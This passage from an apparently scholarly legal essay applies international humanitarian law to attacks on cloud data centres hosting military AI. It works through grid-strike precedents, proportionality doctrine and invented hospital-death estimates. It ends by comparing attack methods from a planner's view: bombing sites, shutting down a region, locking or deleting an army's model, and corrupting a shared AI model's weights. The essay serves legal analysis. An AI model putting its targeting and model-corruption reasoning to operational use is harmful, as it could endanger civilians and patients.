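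Solntsepyok, a hacker group that Ukraine links to Russian military intelligence, claimed responsibility for the attack on Kyivstar. The group said it attacked the company for providing communications to Ukraine's armed forces, government agencies and police. This resembles a legal argument because it asserts that Kyivstar contributed to Ukraine's military effort. But the group made the claim on a messaging app, and the Russian government never adopted it.

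Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attack had little effect on the military, which did not rely on ordinary mobile networks. He had a motive to play down the damage. If he was right, the attackers gained little militarily from an operation that left millions of people without phone service.

### Caracas

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump said the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had provided "layering effects". Many news outlets concluded that hackers had caused the blackout.

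Defense One (2026) writes that cyber operations targeted radar, the internet and the power grid, but does not attribute this to an official. Officials have confirmed less. Rudd (2026), the head of Cyber Command, says in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that its personnel integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but does not describe the effects. At a Senate hearing in January, a defence official declined to discuss specifics, according to DefenseScoop.

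Physical evidence suggests that damage to substations caused the blackout in Caracas. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of bullet holes and destroyed equipment at three or more substations, and specialists who reviewed them said this damage alone could explain the outages. By February, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that a cyberattack cut the power. Former officials and experts who spoke to Axios for *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) were more inclined to see a cyber operation. Both explanations could be true, because hackers might have cut the power briefly before attacks by aircraft prolonged the outage.

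The effect on civilians seems to have been small. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that few areas lost power and that the outages lasted a couple of hours. Airwars, a monitoring group, reported no civilian harm at the substations.

A longer outage could have been deadly. In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), the researcher Louise Marie Hurel writes that a 2019 blackout across most of Venezuela reportedly led to 26 deaths, as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. She adds that a neglected grid is easier to break into, but that the effects of an attack are harder to contain. American planners therefore had reason to keep the outage short, but they have not said whether they tried to or, if so, whether the law was the reason.

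The legal explanation that the US government did publish concerns the president's authority to order the raid. According to KEYT, a Californian television station, Justice Department lawyers argued in a memo that the president had this authority under the US constitution. They reached no definitive conclusion on how international law applied, because in their view it did not restrict the president "as a matter of domestic law".

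### Iraq's power grid in 1991

Air strikes on power grids are the closest physical precedent for disabling a cloud region, because in both cases a single system serves military and civilian users who cannot easily be separated. According to Hathaway and colleagues, most accounts trace the modern targeting of "dual-use" objects to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity system. The legal groundwork predates that war, since a 1980 US Air Force handbook already allowed attacks on economic targets that gave "only indirect support" to enemy operations, provided the support was effective and the attack offered a definite military advantage.

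By the end of the 1991 war, Iraq was generating only a few percent of its pre-war electricity. Water pumps and sewage treatment plants stopped, and people fell ill from contaminated water. Researchers tried to estimate how many died.

- The Harvard Study Team, which visited Iraq in spring 1991, forecast that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year from the delayed effects of the war.
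- A household survey published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992 estimated about 46,900 extra child deaths from January to August 1991.
- The demographer Beth Daponte estimated in 1993 that 111,000 Iraqis of all ages had died from the war's later effects on health.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things and because the first was a forecast. None isolates the effect of losing electricity, because Iraq was also under strict economic sanctions and its government was crushing uprisings that drove more than a million people from their homes.

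In 2017, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated a well-known 1999 mortality survey, and that child mortality had not risen dramatically during the sanctions years. Their criticism weakens claims about the 1990s as a whole more than claims about the summer of 1991. A planner could not responsibly reuse any of these numbers, but it is well established that a failed grid can lead to unsafe water and disease.

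The United States publicly explained its 1991 attacks on Iraq's power grid, which makes them a more useful legal precedent than most cyber operations. In its 1992 report, the Pentagon said it was impossible to cut power to command centres and chemical weapons factories without also cutting it to the public. Planners had asked pilots to hit switching yards and avoid the generator halls, which take far longer to rebuild, but some units bombed the generators.

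Colonel John Warden, a planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the Washington Post that year that the damage to the country's power grid gave the coalition "long-term leverage" because Saddam Hussein would need foreign help to restore the electricity. That is a political advantage, but the definition of a military objective requires a military advantage.

### Serbia's power grid in 1999

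NATO first attacked Serbia's grid in early May 1999 with bombs that scatter conductive fibres, which short-circuit power lines but cause little lasting damage. About 70 percent of Serbia lost electricity, and engineers restored much of the supply within days. Later in the month NATO switched to explosives, which caused longer outages and disrupted Belgrade's water supply.

NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that the Yugoslav army's command and control systems ran on electricity. He also said that if President Slobodan Milošević wanted his people to have water and electricity, he only had to accept NATO's conditions. The first statement describes a military advantage, while the second suggests that NATO was using civilian hardship to force a settlement. It is hard to tell how much each reason influenced the choice of targets.

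The Yugoslavia tribunal did not resolve whether NATO's attacks on the power grid were lawful. In 2000, a committee advising its prosecutor recommended against investigating NATO's campaign. The committee looked closely at five incidents, including the bombing of Serbia's state broadcaster, but not at the attacks on the grid.

### Ukraine's power grid and the ICC warrants

Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for a few hours in December 2015, and Ukraine and the United States blamed Russia. Missiles and drones have done far more damage. Hathaway and colleagues cite a study that identified 223 Russian strikes on Ukraine's power system between October 2022 and April 2023. Millions of people lost electricity, heat or water, often in freezing weather.

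In December 2022 President Putin presented Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid as a response to Ukraine's attack on the bridge to Crimea. After a strike on a power station in April 2024, he said the strikes affected Ukraine's military industry "in a very direct way". Retaliation does not make a civilian object a lawful target. The claim about military industry could justify a strike on a particular power station, but not on a whole grid.

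In 2024 the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, issued four arrest warrants over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The March warrants were for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. The June warrants were for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff.

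All four face charges of directing attacks at civilian objects, causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, and inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. The second charge is a rare attempt to enforce the proportionality rule in a criminal court. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects. They added that, even for installations that may have been military objectives, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive, which is the court's threshold for a crime.

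The judges' reasoning therefore allows that some power stations may have been lawful targets, and implies that civilian harm can make an attack on such a target criminal. But the court published only a summary, and it is unclear from it whether the judges counted the loss of electricity itself or only the deaths, illness and physical damage that followed. The warrants do not resolve the dispute between the whole-object view and the ICRC view.

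A warrant also requires much less proof than a conviction. The standard is only "reasonable grounds to believe", no defence lawyer has tested the evidence in court, and Russia rejects the court's authority.

The warrants concern missiles, but in March 2023 the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, urged the ICC prosecutor to charge five Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure as war crimes too. The center's Lindsay Freeman argues in the Lieber Institute post that a grid does not become a military objective because the armed forces use one building it supplies. Schmitt would agree about the grid as a whole. Freeman goes further and calls the traditional approach to dual-use objects outdated, which amounts to proposing a change in established practice.

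### Threats and strikes against Iran's grid

In April 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran if its government did not accept a deal. Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, defended the threat on three television programmes. He said that infrastructure with military uses was a legitimate target and that Iran's grid powered a war economy largely controlled by the Revolutionary Guard.

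Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* accepts that some of the threatened Iranian power plants and bridges could be lawful targets. But it rejects the threat against an entire category of infrastructure, because the military gain from destroying the tenth or the last power plant would be hard to identify. It also argues that the stated purpose, forcing Iran to make concessions, suggests that some of the strikes might offer no military advantage.

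By July, American strikes had hit Iranian energy sites, railways and telecoms networks, according to Just Security's primer on civilian infrastructure. Iran attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination. Iran first publicly acknowledged the attacks on its own grid on 17 July (Associated Press, *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity*, 2026).

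### How much this practice proves about the law

The cases differ sharply in how much the responsible party has admitted and explained.

| Operation | Who has acknowledged it | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi banks, 2003 (called off) | Former US officials, mostly anonymous | Fear of financial damage worldwide |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Nobody | None |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Nobody; Russia denies it | None |
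| Viasat, 2022 | Nobody; Russia denies it | None |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | A hacker group | The company served the army, government and police |
| Caracas power cut, 2026 | US officials admit only to unspecified cyber effects | None specific to the grid |
| Iraqi grid, 1991 | United States | Military sites needed the power; political leverage |
| Serbian grid, 1999 | NATO | Command systems needed the power; pressure on Milošević |
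| Ukrainian grid, since 2022 | Russia | Harm to military industry; retaliation |
| Iranian grid, 2026 | United States | Shared military use; pressure for a deal |

Restraint is weak evidence of a legal duty if the state had another reason for it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that abstaining from an act can create customary law only if states abstain because they feel bound to. The United States spared Iraq's banks because it feared for the world's financial system, so the decision does not show that it thought the attack unlawful. The limits built into Stuxnet are also weak evidence as long as nobody will explain the reasons for them.

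Schmitt's two voluntary policies would protect civilians if an armed force adopted them, but they too would do little to establish a rule.

The fact that states have carried out harmful operations does not show that the law permits them. A state that acts in secret claims no right to do so, and other states may not know whom to protest against. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice can be evidence that they accept it as law only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days of NotPetya, but the United States, Britain and other allies did not do so publicly until February 2018, and they condemned the attack without detailed legal argument.

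States have good operational reasons for secrecy. According to RUSI's commentary, disclosure reveals an attacker's methods to adversaries and can lead to the attacker losing access to their networks. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) indicates how much activity may go undisclosed, though many of those missions were probably defensive. The United States, Britain and Australia have acknowledged cyber operations against the Islamic State group, but these admissions are exceptions.

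Public protest can also be ambiguous. In 2024 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the United States had spoken to Ukraine about its targeting of critical infrastructure. An ally may object to a strike because it thinks the strike is unlawful, or because it fears escalation or higher oil prices. An objection without a stated reason adds little to customary international law.

The grid cases are better evidence because governments defended their attacks. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that when a state appears to break a rule but defends its conduct by claiming an exception, it tends to confirm the rule. Governments that bomb a grid usually claim that the enemy's forces depend on it. In doing so, they accept that they need a military reason, even when they also admit that they want to apply political pressure.

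The American justifications support a broad idea of what counts as a military objective, and Hathaway and colleagues worry that US practice shapes the law for everyone. None of the official explanations for Iraq, Serbia or Ukraine sets out how much civilian harm the attacker expected or why it considered that harm acceptable. These explanations are evidence that states feel obliged to name a military target, but they give little help in deciding how many hospitals an attacker may cut off from a shared service to disable an army's AI model.

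## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

A warring party with good evidence that a data centre hosts its enemy's military AI service must decide before attacking whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates.

The treaty does not define "concrete and direct" or "excessive". Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* summarises a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about 20 experts, many of them military lawyers, debated the terms. They spoke as individuals, so their views are not the official position of any government or of the ICRC, which co-hosted the meeting.

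### What counts as an advantage

The experts agreed that an advantage is "concrete" if it is real and a commander can define and quantify it, but they disagreed about what makes it "direct". One proposed that the advantage should follow from the attack in a single causal step. Several others said armed forces would reject such a mechanical test and would count any advantage the attack brings about. In its 2023 paper, the ICRC excludes advantages that are remote or would appear only in the long term.

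Slowing an army's intelligence work on the night of the attack would pass any of these tests, but delaying a model that the army hopes to use next year might not. The ICRC's 1987 commentary treats "concrete and direct" as a higher standard than the "definite" advantage that makes an object a lawful target. On that reading, a supercomputer training a military model could be a lawful target, but the attacker could count little of the eventual gain when weighing it against civilian deaths.

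The advantage must also be military, which excludes damage to civilian morale. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the two countries' 1998–2000 war, blurred this limit by describing "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as an evident military advantage. Schmitt objects in Just Security that this effectively removes the word "military" from the rule. His objection is especially strong for shared AI services, because if political pressure counted, the public's distress at losing banking and hospital services would become a reason to attack.

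Protecting the attacker's own soldiers and civilians counts as a military advantage. If the enemy army uses the AI model to choose targets for missile strikes on the attacker's cities, the attacker can count the lives it would save by disabling the model. It can still count the threat even if its air defences would stop most of the missiles. The Quebec experts reasoned that a state would otherwise have less freedom to attack because it had protected its own people.

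### One strike or the whole operation

When they ratified Additional Protocol I, ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared that they would judge the advantage of an "attack as a whole" and not of its isolated parts. The usual example is from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges and fuel dumps in the Pas-de-Calais to make Germany expect a landing there instead of in Normandy. Each raid achieved little by itself, but together they supported a very valuable deception.

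The Quebec experts thought that an "attack as a whole" must still be a finite operation. If an attacker could count the value of winning the war, almost any civilian harm would look acceptable. The ICRC adds that the attacker must measure harm and advantage on the same scale.

Suppose a cloud provider moves an army's software to a second data centre when the first fails, and then to a third. Striking one building gains the attacker a few hours, while striking all three could stop the army's work for days. The attacker may treat the three strikes as one operation and count the larger gain, but it must then add up the civilian harm from all three. If it weighed the whole gain against the harm at each building separately, it would count the same advantage three times.

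Gill says that the cyber and missile parts of an attack on one target form a single act. A planner therefore cannot separately approve a harmless-looking cyber operation if its purpose is to open the way for a missile.

### The reasonable commander

The usual test comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal's (ICTY) trial judgment on a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They added that the obligation to spare civilians as much as possible must guide the attacker's assessment.

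Three years earlier, the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor had proposed the standard of a "reasonable military commander". It accepted that commanders would disagree in close cases but thought that many would recognise clearly disproportionate harm. Some lawyers distrust a standard that lets soldiers set their own limits. According to the record from Quebec, several experts had put the same scenario to different armed forces and received radically different answers, which gives these lawyers some support.

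Others in Quebec argued that the legal standard cannot vary with each army's habits, because an army that took great care to avoid civilian deaths would otherwise have to meet a stricter rule than one that ignored them.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker could foresee. In 2010, ten civilians died when Israeli forces boarded a ship that was trying to break the blockade of Gaza. The ICC prosecutor's office concluded in 2015 that the boarding had not been disproportionate, because the Israeli forces probably expected some casualties but not ten deaths.

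But an attacker must keep its expectations up to date. One expert said that if earlier attacks in a war repeatedly did more harm than forecast, the attacker should change its forecasts. After the long repairs in Russia and the Gulf, someone planning to bomb a data centre in December 2026 could not reasonably assume that service would return in three days.

### Why there is no exchange rate

No treaty or court has set the number of civilian deaths that a given military gain can justify. One reason is that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Another is that the value of the same gain changes from day to day, since disabling an army's intelligence software matters far more just before an offensive than during a lull. Attackers could also treat a published number as an allowance, and defenders could use it to work out how many civilians to keep near a target to protect it.

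The word "excessive" gives little guidance on how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. One of the Quebec experts reported that the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested the word while states were negotiating the Protocol, and that the states adopted it without much discussion. Gill notes that "excessive" does not always mean "extensive". Many deaths may be lawful if the military advantage is great enough, and a few may be unlawful if it is slight.

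Military manuals mostly give obvious examples. An army may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing next to it, but it may not bombard a village to hit one sniper. Gisel collects some harder cases that courts and prosecutors have dealt with.

- The Galić judges considered the shelling of a football match near Sarajevo. Off-duty soldiers were among a crowd of about 200 that included many children. The judges did not know how many soldiers were there, but they found that the expected civilian harm was excessive.
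- Germany's federal prosecutor examined an air strike on fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized in Afghanistan. He concluded in 2010 that the attack would not have been disproportionate even if the officer who ordered it had expected dozens of civilian deaths, because it would also destroy the fuel and kill senior Taliban.
- In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges found it disproportionate to shell an apartment where a Serb leader might have been staying. The appeals judges rejected this, noting that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings on casualties or damage.

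These cases do not provide a scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The experts also discussed a hypothetical strike on the leader of the Islamic State group and two junior commanders that would kill about 15 civilians. One expert felt there was no clear answer, and most thought the law could work while leaving commanders some room for judgement.

The experts agreed that civilian lives count equally, whatever the person's age or role, although one would have given medical staff more weight. An 85-year-old who dies because a hospital's AI service is down would therefore count as much as a child. The experts also agreed that lives count for more than property, and that property counts for more when civilians depend on it.

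The standing orders of some armed forces set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve a strike. In recent conflicts this threshold has fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. It determines who can approve a strike, but not whether the strike is lawful. Other forces use a grid to rate harm and advantage as low, medium or high, and rule out strikes that combine high harm with low advantage.

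### The higher bar for a crime

The Statute of the International Criminal Court requires more to convict a person than the Protocol requires to find an attack unlawful. The prosecution must show that the expected harm was "clearly excessive" and that the accused launched the attack knowing it would cause that harm. The Statute also refers to the "overall" military advantage, which may arise later than the attack or in a different place. Some lawyers think this widens what an attacker may count as an advantage, but the ICRC told the states drafting the Statute that the word could not change existing law.

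A state can therefore break the proportionality rule without any of its commanders committing a crime. The Quebec experts warned against applying the criminal standard to the ordinary rule, because an attacker would then be free to cause harm that was excessive but not clearly excessive.

The ICC judges applied this higher bar when they issued warrants over Russia's strikes on Ukraine's grid. In *Strategy of darkness*, Renault (2026) interprets their reasoning as based on the millions of people affected and the winter timing of the strikes. That is plausible, since the campaign ran from October to March, but the court's announcement of two of the warrants, *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), mentions neither point.

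### Sixty hospitals, with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented to show how an estimate works. Suppose that the enemy's cyber unit can shut down the imagined region's AI service for 72 hours, and that each of the 60 hospitals admits 100 emergency patients a day. The outage would affect 18,000 patients. Forty hospitals switch to the region abroad, leaving 20 hospitals, with 6,000 patients, without a fallback.

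If 2 percent of emergency patients normally die, 120 of the 6,000 would die without the outage, and the attacker does not count those deaths. If the outage raises the death rate by 5 percent, from 2 to 2.1 percent, it causes six additional deaths. If it raises the rate by 30 percent, to 2.6 percent, it causes 36.

The higher rise is close to what researchers found in American hospitals during ransomware attacks. The lower one is probably more realistic for the loss of an AI model alone.

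The number of hospitals without a fallback matters as much as the death rate.

| Hospitals without the service | Patients affected | Extra deaths if the rate rises 5% | Extra deaths if the rate rises 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 6 | 36 |
| 40 | 12,000 | 12 | 72 |
| 60 | 18,000 | 18 | 108 |

Unless the enemy can find out how many hospitals have failover, it should plan on a number nearer the last row than the second.

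Backups can also reduce the military advantage of disabling the service. If the army can move its work to another region in six hours, it loses only six of the 72 hours, rather than all 72 as in the original example, where it has no copy.

The length of an outage is still only a rough measure of the attacker's military advantage, which depends on what the opposing army cannot do during that time. Suppose its intelligence staff identify 40 possible targets a day with the model and ten without it. They would then identify 90 fewer possible targets during a three-day outage, and seven or eight fewer during a six-hour one. An attacker about to launch an offensive would gain more from either outage than one expecting a quiet week.

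| | Army loses 6 hours | Army loses 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 extra deaths | Probably excessive, unless those hours are critical | Probably not excessive |
| 36 extra deaths | Almost certainly excessive | Reasonable commanders could disagree |

The table's verdicts are judgements and don't follow from the arithmetic. The German prosecutor's view of the fuel tankers suggests that some lawyers would accept 36 deaths for a large military gain, but it is hard to imagine a reasonable commander accepting that many to slow an army's intelligence work for one morning.

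If a missile strike kept the service down for 30 days, the 20 hospitals would admit 60,000 emergency patients in that time, and the same percentages would give 60 to 360 extra deaths. The true figure would probably be lower, because hospitals adapt. An army with a working backup would still lose only six hours, so the longer outage would increase the civilian harm without increasing the military gain.

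### How the rules on counting change the result

Under both the whole-object view and the ICRC view, the attacker counts patients who die, so the figures of six and 36 stay the same. The choice between the views affects only whether the attacker also counts the hospitals' lost use of the service and, in a missile strike, the destruction of their servers.

With 36 deaths expected, these additions would rarely change the outcome. They could if doctors were able to manage on paper and the attacker expected no deaths. An attacker that took the whole-object view and counted only physical harm would then have no civilian harm to weigh, and could lawfully shut down the service for six hours' advantage. Under the ICRC view, it would have to ask whether so small an advantage justified disabling a service in 20 hospitals.

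Suppose also that one in ten of the affected patients is a wounded soldier, and that delayed scans and treatments later kill 15 civilians. A narrow reading leaves out both groups, which lowers the estimates to about five and 32 deaths. A broad reading includes both, which raises the estimates to 21 and 51. Moving from the narrow reading to the broad one roughly quadruples the lower estimate but raises the higher one by only about 60%, so legal disputes about indirect harm matter most when an outage kills few people immediately.

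### Uncertain estimates

A planner will not know whether to expect six deaths or 36. One method is to weight each outcome by its probability. If the planner thinks there is an 80 percent chance of six deaths and a 20 percent chance of 36, the weighted average is 12. The same method works for the military advantage. If there is an even chance that the army has a hidden backup, its expected loss is 39 hours, the average of six hours with a backup and 72 without one.

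Most of the Quebec experts linked the word "concrete" to the likelihood of success. In their example, a 50 percent chance that an enemy commander is in a building adds to the advantage of bombing it, but less than certainty would. Some thought that the likelihood and size of an advantage could make up for each other only to a point, so a huge but extremely unlikely advantage would not count at all.

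The other method is to plan for the worst plausible case, which here means 36 deaths. The treaty's phrase "may be expected" fits the average better, and planners can imagine a catastrophic outcome for almost any operation. But the average can hide a serious risk. Here, an attacker that uses the average of 12 deaths accepts a one in five chance of 36. The ICRC's 1987 commentary says that where there is reason to hesitate, the interests of civilians should prevail.

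A sensible compromise is to use the average and then ask whether the attack would still be acceptable at 36 deaths. If not, the planner has reason to delay and find out more about the hospitals. The planner should also estimate civilian harm and military advantage in the same way. An attacker that weighs an average of 12 deaths against the best possible result, 72 hours, biases the comparison in its own favour.

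### Strikes that remove the backups

The estimate of six to 36 deaths assumes that 40 hospitals can switch to a cloud region abroad. If the army rebuilds its model in that region after the first attack, the enemy might shut that region down too, for another 72 hours. This second operation would cut off the 40 hospitals, which have 12,000 patients, and add 12 to 72 deaths, for a total of 18 to 108. Whether the enemy may attack a service in another country is a separate question.

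An attacker that launches a second operation must judge it under the conditions the first one created, so it cannot reuse its first estimate. If it planned both as a single attack, it should have weighed their combined harm and advantage before launching the first.

The military gain may also grow from one strike to the next, because an army suffers more from losing its last copy of the service than its first. But if the army has its own reserved backup and the hospitals do not, further strikes on the commercial sites would cause more civilian deaths while gaining the attacker almost nothing.

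Lawyers disagree about whether a series of strikes can be unlawful when each one is lawful by itself. In the *Kupreškić* case in 2000, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal said it could be, if most of the attacks were of doubtful legality and together put civilians in excessive danger. The committee on NATO's bombing called this a progressive statement of the law, but said that an accumulation of lawful attacks is not in itself a crime. The Quebec experts also rejected letting the general damage done in a war affect the assessment of a particular attack.

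The ICC found another way to consider the campaign against Ukraine's grid as a whole. It treated the strikes as a course of conduct against the civilian population under a state policy, which is part of the definition of a crime against humanity. Prosecutors could use the same approach against a state that set out to deprive civilians of computing, but not if the attacker's real aim each time was to disable an army's software.

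### False precision

Many lawyers and soldiers distrust calculations like these because the inputs are guesses and the result can look more reliable than they are. The invented figures give up to 36 deaths at the 20 hospitals, while the Medicare study's rate gives eight or nine. The gap exists partly because Medicare mainly covers older patients and partly because 100 emergency admissions a day is a lot for many American hospitals. The invented calculation also ignores patients already in hospital when the outage began.

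A more serious objection is that numbers can distort the decision. Deaths are easier to count than disability or months of pain, so a planner may count only the deaths. One of the Quebec experts warned that checklists can lead commanders to tick boxes instead of looking at the whole situation. The last step, comparing 36 deaths with 72 hours of lost intelligence work, remains a moral judgement however carefully someone prepares the numbers.

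The best reply is that an attacker cannot avoid estimating. A commander who approves the shutdown without a calculation still assumes something about how many hospitals have backups and how long the outage will last, but nobody can see or question those assumptions. Even rough figures help planners see which facts are worth investigating. In this example, learning how many hospitals can switch regions would change the estimate far more than a better figure for normal mortality. Planners can also reduce the risk of false precision by reporting a range and listing the harms they could not count.

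Armed forces with advanced technology already use software to estimate the harm from a bomb, based on the weapon, the time of day and how crowded the area is. The experts stressed that this estimate is only one factor in a commander's decision. Such tools deal mainly with blast and debris, and the ICRC says that states should adapt their methods for cyber operations. Few armed forces have published how they estimate harm from cyber operations.

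Written estimates would also help investigators, since the appeals judges in the Gotovina case faulted a finding of disproportionality for lacking a concrete assessment of the military advantage. Technologically advanced armed forces usually keep records of their targeting decisions. Some of the Quebec experts wanted states to publish these records after a war, while others feared that future enemies would learn how much civilian harm a state will accept and exploit that knowledge.

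## Precautions the attacker must take

An attacker can pass the proportionality test and still break the law by failing to take precautions. Suppose the enemy in the imagined region expects a 72-hour shutdown of the AI service to kill six patients, and a reasonable commander would accept those deaths to stop the army's intelligence work for three days. If locking the army's account would stop that work for just as long without affecting the hospitals, the deaths are avoidable and Article 57 forbids the shutdown. In the Just Security primer, Schmitt says attackers must consider feasible precautions in every attack, alongside proportionality. The ICC's Statute has no separate crime of failing to take precautions, so a commander would probably not be tried there for a breach like this.

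Most of the duties require only what is feasible. *Principle of precautions*, in CCDCOE's online Cyber Law Toolkit, defines feasible as "practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances prevailing at the time", including military and humanitarian considerations. The standard changes with experience, so a precaution that few planners would have thought of in March 2026 may be feasible in December. The ICRC casebook, a teaching resource, lists the target's importance and urgency among the relevant factors, and says it often remains controversial which precautions are feasible.

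### Verifying the target

An attacker cannot verify that a cloud region is a military objective by looking at it, because a building that runs targeting software looks like one that runs a supermarket's website.

Some information about which cloud services armed forces use is public. According to The Intercept, Microsoft serves its two Pentagon-only cloud regions from Des Moines, Iowa, and northern Virginia, and Oracle has Pentagon sites in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on the public cloud, and that Amazon hosts Maven, an American military system built by Palantir. An attacker can use such information to identify the company involved, but seldom the specific building.

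The provider knows more than the attacker but has no reason to help, and its knowledge is also limited. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud. Buzatu adds that providers can move work between sites as demand changes, which is another reason the information goes out of date.

Before a strike, an attacker could scan hospitals' internet addresses, as researchers did to track the CrowdStrike failure. The scan might show which patient portals are hosted in the region, but it would miss a records program that sends requests out to an AI model. Reports of earlier outages can help identify hospitals with failover, since a hospital that kept working through the last regional failure probably has it.

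The best evidence of who the service's tenants are would come from breaking into the provider's network and reading the account list, but that intrusion may also expose patients' files. Lubin, in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care*, thinks the duty of constant care is the most promising rule in IHL for protecting civilians' data. On that view, a cyber unit trying to identify the tenants should read the account names without opening the files.

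The Cyber Law Toolkit recommends that planners also map the links between military and civilian networks and identify those that serve specially protected objects, such as hospitals. This takes technical skill. Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, argues in a personal capacity that legal advisers who do not understand how the systems interact cannot advise a commander on them. Her example, in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), is a strike on a communications node that also silences an air-raid warning system further along the same network.

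Checking all this takes time, which attackers working from an AI-generated target list may not have. Buzatu calculates that reviewing 500 recommendations in a day, at 15 to 30 minutes each, would take 125 to 250 hours of work, or about 16 to 32 people, not counting commanders and lawyers. Half an hour is far too short to review a data centre with hundreds of unknown tenants, and a fixed target rarely has to be attacked that quickly.

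The enemy in the imagined region has drones that could reach all three buildings tonight, but it is not yet allowed to strike them because it knows only that the army is a tenant.

### Choosing the means

After identifying its target, an attacker must choose the weapon and method that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. The hypothetical enemy can bomb, or it can shut down the whole service with a cyber operation. In a few weeks, it might also be able to get into the army's account.

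Bombing one of the provider's three sites could achieve very little, because if the other two take over, the intelligence staff and the hospitals both keep working. The attacker will then be tempted to bomb all three, since that would give the most certain result and a satellite photograph could confirm it the next morning. Doing so would also end service for every user for months, endanger anyone inside the buildings, and be impossible to undo.

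A temporary shutdown cuts off the same users for less time. On the invented figures, it would lead to 6 to 36 deaths over 72 hours if 40 hospitals switched to the region abroad. Its main advantage is that the attacker can end it, but only if the cyber unit plans for that, for example by encrypting the servers' data and keeping the key instead of erasing the data. However, engineers might restore the service sooner than the attacker wants.

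Locking the army's account leaves the hospitals' service running. The planner should still find out what else the army runs from that account, because a military hospital or an alert system might depend on it. The weakness of this method is that the provider can confirm its customer's identity by telephone and restore access within hours.

The effect of deleting the army's adapted model would last longer because the intelligence staff never copied it. In this case, the method that is safest for civilians may also do the most military damage, though that will not be true against an army that keeps good backups.

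Corrupting the shared model so that it gives wrong answers is the most dangerous option for patients relative to what the attacker gains. Failover does not protect the 40 hospitals that have it from wrong answers, and one of the faults in Claude in 2025 lasted almost two weeks. The 60 hospitals would admit 84,000 emergency patients in 14 days. If the corruption went unnoticed for that long and wrong answers seriously harmed one in a thousand of those patients, 84 people would be seriously harmed. The provider could reload the correct weights quickly once it noticed, but wrong summaries would remain in patients' files.

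The military effect of corruption is also hard to predict. Intelligence analysts might spot the errors before busy doctors do, or they might believe them and the army might fire at the wrong street. Gillard's exception for harm that results from someone else's conduct could take any resulting deaths out of the proportionality assessment. But a planner who wants the enemy to misdirect its missiles can hardly call those deaths unforeseeable, and should at least consider what the missiles might hit.

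An attacker could avoid most of the danger to hospitals by corrupting only the army's adapted version. Feeding bad translations to an intelligence staff would normally be a lawful ruse under IHL, which allows tricks that mislead an enemy without abusing the protection the law gives to people such as medics.

| Method | Expected civilian harm | Reversible? | Certainty of military effect | Feasible for the invented enemy? |
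|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb one building | Depends on whether the other two take over | No | Low | Only after it learns which building the army uses |
| Bomb all three | Very high, with months of lost service | No | High | Only with evidence against each building |
| Shut the region down for 72 hours | High at hospitals without failover | Yes, if planned that way | Medium | Yes |
| Lock the army's account | Very low | Yes | Low, perhaps only hours | Perhaps in a few weeks |
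| Delete the army's adapted model | Very low | No | High if no copy exists | Perhaps in a few weeks |
| Corrupt the shared model | High, and staff may not notice | Only in part | Low | Unknown |
| Corrupt the army's adapted model | Low, apart from misdirected fire | Yes | Low | Perhaps in a few weeks |

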